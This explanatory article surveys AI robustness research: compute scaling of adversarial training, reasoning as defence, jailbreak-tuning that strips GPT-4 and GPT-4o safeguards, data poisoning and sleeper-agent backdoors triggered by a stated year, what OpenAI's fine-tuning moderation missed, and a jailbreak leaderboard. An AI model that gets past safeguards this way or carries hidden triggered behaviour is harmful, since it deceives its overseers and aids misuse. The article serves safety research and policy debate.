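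A straight line with slope *s* on such a graph means that the attacker's compute *A* depends on the defender's compute *D* as *A = kD^s*, where *k* is a constant. When the defender doubles *D*, the attacker needs 2^*s* times as much compute to keep the same success rate. At a slope of 1, the attacker has to double its compute too. At a slope of 0.6, an illustrative value rather than one from the paper, the attacker needs only about 50% more, since 2^0.6 is about 1.5. After ten doublings at that slope, the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute and the attacker 64 times as much.

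All the slopes in the 2025 paper's main graph were below 1, so for a model of any given size, an attacker could keep up with the defender without fully matching the defender's increases. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

A central point of Gleave's talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), given at the Santa Cruz workshop on 25 October, was that the slope doesn't show who spends more to begin with. From the results available then, he described a roughly proportional relationship, in which a developer has to double spending on adversarial training to double what the attacker must spend. But the developer was already spending orders of magnitude more than the attacker, a balance Gleave called "very offense dominated".

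Gleave compares a whole training run with an attack on one input. A developer does the training once, but a spammer who needs a new set of tokens for every message has to repeat the attack each time. The comparison is about right for someone who needs an answer to only one dangerous question.

Gleave did not expect larger models to change the balance between attackers and defenders much, because they are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets. He still called adversarial training "low hanging fruit" and recommended it to the leading developers, who have far more compute than a non-profit.

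In the 2025 paper, Howe and colleagues were more hopeful about the long run. Their graph has a line for each model size, and the lines for larger models are further up and to the left, which means the attacker needs more compute relative to the defender. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it, even though every line had a slope below 1.

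That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model that received adversarial training had about 12 billion parameters, and attack still took far less compute than defence. The researchers do not predict the model size at which the two would take equal compute. Their measure of defence compute also leaves out pretraining, which takes much more compute than the adversarial training. Extra pretraining compute counts as part of the defence only if a developer makes the model larger for the sake of robustness.

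### How far the results apply

The experiments are directly relevant to the classifiers that filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but less informative about the chatbot itself. Early tests on text-generating Qwen2.5 models gave similar results, but covered only that model family.

Answering a question after his talk, Gleave said that enough adversarial training should be able to eliminate attacks that use strings of odd tokens. But he thought that some attacks that use social manipulation, such as getting a model to adopt a persona, might become more effective as models become more capable.

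Adversarial training was the only defence that the team studied in depth. Finding attacked examples with less compute could improve the slopes, and developers can combine several defences. A simple defence is to reject text to which a language model assigns very low probability. But in a small test, BEAST increased the peak improbability in only 2 of 21 examples, so such a filter would miss many attacks or block many ordinary messages.

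### Newer models

In tests of newer and larger models, size and capability have mostly been poor predictors of robustness. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten models from eight companies with conversational attacks that adapted to the model's replies. The correlation between parameter count and attack success was -0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as ten times larger than GPT-4o, was not proportionally more robust.

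Comparisons between commercial models can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in safety training. A large model with poor safety training can easily do worse than a small one with good training, which could hide a benefit of scale. The Pythia models avoid this problem, but they are small and old.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a correlation of -0.64 between model size and attack success, meaning that attacks tended to succeed less often against larger models. With only seven models, the correlation was not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded 18% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 31% against a 3-billion-parameter one, but 62% against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

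Reward models are a closer match to FAR.AI's classifiers because they also judge text rather than write it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models from one series with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted extra sentences worked better on larger models. Newer versions are not reliably safer either. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Fable 5.

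Capability may help more when there is no attacker. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested agents by disturbing their interactions in controlled ways. More capable models tended to lose less performance, but the trend was weak. On one benchmark, the losses of two DeepSeek models with almost the same capability score differed more than tenfold.

### Time to reason

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers, by letting it reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested this on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, which had not been adversarially trained for the tasks. In one test the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker tried to make it answer 42, and in another it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. On many tasks, attack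 success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, though in some cases a little reasoning made the attack more effective at first.

The results were mixed for requests to help with wrongdoing. Attackers often found wording that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules, and more reasoning did not remove that ambiguity. FAR.AI's results on classifiers may not apply to such requests, since the researchers chose classifiers because the right answer was clear.

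Later tests gave mixed results on how much reasoning helps. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, reasoning made the same model substantially more robust. In the agent competition, it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a possible explanation: reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. If so, longer reasoning would add to the benefits of adversarial training but would not replace it.

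*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that smaller open models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, provided that the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution, because attackers can sometimes extract it.

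## Fine-tuning access and model safeguards

Someone who uses a language model through a chat window controls only the text that goes in. A customer with fine-tuning access can also change the model's parameters, without seeing them, by supplying example inputs and the outputs they should produce. The developer's servers adjust the parameters to make such outputs more likely, and the customer gets a private version of the model.

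Safety training uses examples to teach a model to refuse, and those refusals depend on the same parameters as everything else the model does. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't protect the refusals, so new examples can undo them. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM found that this can happen even when customers don't intend it, according to *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

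FAR.AI began testing whether fine-tuning could remove safeguards from OpenAI's models in 2023. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque et al., 2023; revised August 2024) found that a little fine-tuning removed core safeguards from GPT-4. The team also misdirected assistants connected to tools and documents. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (Bowen, Murphy et al., October 2024) reported that "jailbreak-tuning", which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak, led GPT-4o to answer virtually any harmful question. A follow-up, *Illusory Safety* (2025), reports the same weakness in the strongest models that Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune at the time.

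### Three routes for harmful data

The same team also studied whether larger models are easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) first appeared in August 2024, and its final version appeared at the AAAI conference the next year. The team fine-tuned 24 open-weight models that had already gone through safety training. The models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from eight series in the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Yi families.

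The researchers considered three ways harmful data might reach a model. In malicious fine-tuning, a customer mixes harmful examples into a harmless dataset to remove the model's refusals. In imperfect curation, the harmful data gets in by accident. For example, a company might want an even-handed assistant for editing news but collect articles that lean to one side, so that the model picks up the slant. In deliberate contamination, someone puts material online hoping that a developer will collect it for training. That material could create a *sleeper agent*, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears and then does something harmful.

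For each of the three cases, the researchers built datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 2% (at most 100) were harmful. In the first case, the harmful examples were compliant answers to harmful questions, and in the second, they were hostile comments about Joe Biden. In the third, models were trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025.

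After each of five passes through the data, the researchers scored the model's behaviour. GPT-4o mini graded the answers to 50 harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. The scales for political bias and insecure code ran from -1 to 1. Because the models started from different levels, the researchers subtracted each model's pre-fine-tuning score and called the difference the *learned vulnerability score*, which would be 0.4 for a model that went from 0.1 to 0.5.

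### Larger models learned faster

To estimate the effect of size, the researchers fitted the equation *score = α + β* log *N*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *α* is a baseline that depends on the model series and the poisoning rate. A positive *β* means that larger models learned more from the same data. After five passes, the results were as follows:

| | Harmful answers | Political bias | Insecure code |
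|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of *β* | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| p-value (chance of a trend this strong if size made no difference) | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.129 |
| Probability that the trend ran the other way in Gemma-2 | 96% | above 99.9% | 64% |

The spacing of the paper's graphs suggests that the logarithms are natural. If so, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.15 to the learned score for harmful answers and 0.09 for political bias. The trend for harmful answers was statistically significant after one pass, while the trend for bias became significant only after four.

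The trend for insecure code was in the same direction, but it could easily be due to chance, so the evidence on sleeper agents is inconclusive. The researchers were still concerned, because Hubinger and colleagues had found earlier in 2024 that safety training was worse at removing hidden behaviour from larger models. If larger models also learn such behaviour faster, it will become easier to plant as well as harder to remove, but there is not yet good evidence that they do.

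Google's Gemma-2 series was the exception, as its larger models seemed to learn less. The researchers had not predicted this, and the most unusual of eight series usually looks more unusual than it is, so they used a Bayesian correction, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The reversal remained after the correction for harmful answers and political bias. One possible cause is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. This may have made the small Gemma-2 models unusually vulnerable without making the large ones safer. Consistent with this, the version with 2 billion parameters did worse than other models of its size.

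Without Gemma-2, the trend is significant for all three datasets after five passes. This is weak evidence, because leaving out the one series that doesn't fit would strengthen almost any trend.

The most likely explanation for the general pattern is that larger models are more sample efficient, as they were in adversarial training. But safety training might also be easier to remove from larger models. Bowen and colleagues suggested distinguishing the two explanations by checking whether size speeds up the learning of harmless behaviour just as much, but they did not run that test.

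Two design choices limit what can be predicted from the study. The researchers saved compute by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, though they thought full fine-tuning was unlikely to change the results much. The lowest non-zero poisoning rate they tested was 0.5%, perhaps orders of magnitude higher than someone planting web pages could achieve. Within the tested range, the effect of model size did not consistently shrink at lower rates.

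### What OpenAI's moderation caught and missed

Bowen and colleagues also submitted the three kinds of dataset to OpenAI's fine-tuning API. OpenAI doesn't publish full details of its moderation, so the extended version of *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) infers them from what the system blocked. OpenAI seems to have added protection with each release. Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, which opened in August 2023, had no special safeguards that the researchers could detect. For GPT-4, in November 2023, OpenAI screened the customer's dataset. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, in the summer of 2024, it also tested the fine-tuned model.

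Except under jailbreak-tuning, the tests on finished models blocked every version of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which had no such test, learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour.

In the political-bias runs, OpenAI blocked GPT-4o mini but let GPT-4o through at every poisoning rate, although GPT-4o's bias score was close to the maximum. A partisan assistant may not break OpenAI's rules, in which case letting GPT-4o through was not a failure, but it is then unclear why OpenAI blocked GPT-4o mini. OpenAI blocked none of the insecure-code runs. Only GPT-4o mini, at the 2% poisoning rate, learned that behaviour to a moderate degree.

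The dataset screen rejected only one dataset. The researchers suspected that a stricter screen would turn away too many harmless customers. There were already false alarms. OpenAI blocked GPT-4o after one fine-tuning run on book excerpts with no harmful examples, but accepted it after another run on the same kind of excerpts.

### A fixed number of documents

A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that model size made almost no difference to whether poisoning worked, which seems at first to contradict FAR.AI's study. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to plant a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish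 after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data and measured how much harmful behavior it learned, while Souly and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more clean text and measured how many poisoned documents it took to plant the backdoor. In the second study, the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but no more poisoned documents.

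The results can be reconciled if clean text dilutes the effect of poisoned documents. Larger models, which were trained on more clean text, would then have to learn more from each poisoned document to end up equally compromised, and Bowen and colleagues would predict that they do. Souly and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their data give it only weak support. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller model sizes made little difference, so the dilution may have been slight. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor later and less thoroughly than the others, but with 500 this difference disappeared.

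The same group's smaller fine-tuning experiments are more directly relevant to FAR.AI's. They also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the dataset, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Bowen and colleagues always used 5,000 examples, so they could not separate the effects of number and share, and their percentages may be better read as counts of 25 to 100 poisoned examples.

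Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than writing subtly insecure code. Anthropic wrote in its summary that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the defender can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has acted. In the Go experiments, by contrast, the attacker trained against a finished program.

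### Fine-tuning access in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* list, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. In July, OpenAI also shut out customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can submit new jobs until 6 January 2027 and can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on.

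OpenAI's public fine-tuning service had not kept up with its best models. In April 2026, a reply in the company's developer forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's public documentation listed no GPT-5 model as available for fine-tuning.

OpenAI gave no safety reason in its notice, so there is little evidence that the closure was a response to FAR.AI's research. Sawers (2026), on the blog of the software company Tessl, links the closure to newer models that need less customisation. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. The moderation OpenAI added in 2023 and 2024 was more clearly a response to misuse.

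### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's more recent tests cover the safeguards that ordinary users encounter, without fine-tuning. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on four leading models in July 2026. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The requests were for help with attacks in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as *universal* if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

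| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low, because the automated grader missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. But the researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the counts don't measure how much practical help an attacker would get.

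The zeros are less conclusive than they look because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, the kind that kept beating KataGo. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the result as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government had restricted access to Fable 5 only weeks earlier, in June, over a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic had addressed by the time the model returned on 1 July.

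Still, the difference between the models is too large to be an artifact of the method. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences, such as separate filters on inputs and outputs, and say other developers could adopt the same defences.

### The case for restricting fine-tuning

Layered defences could also help with fine-tuning, because fine-tuning a model doesn't change a separate filter that the developer runs on its own servers. But the leaderboard tested only prompts, so it is unknown how well these filters would work with a model that had been fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests.

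There is a good case for limiting access to the most capable models until someone shows that their safeguards survive fine-tuning. If customers can train away a model's refusals, selling them fine-tuning is effectively selling the model without refusals. Bowen and colleagues called the existing protections "merely barriers to convenience". Stanford HAI (2024) argued in a policy brief that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is much closer in risk to an open one than the debate usually assumes.

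Most customers do not want to remove a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) promoted fine-tuning as a way to make models faster, cheaper and more accurate. Restrictions on fine-tuning burden all these customers, while a determined attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model instead. The benefit of restrictions therefore depends on how much more dangerous the closed model is than the best open one, and it may be close to zero for a small or old model.

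FAR.AI found the weaknesses in GPT-4 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, and Souly and colleagues used it for some of their experiments. Once the API closes to new fine-tuning jobs, outside researchers will need OpenAI's cooperation to repeat such tests on its models. OpenAI could offer access to vetted researchers and businesses, much as it first opened GPT-4 fine-tuning only to selected customers, and keep testing the fine-tuned models before anyone uses them.
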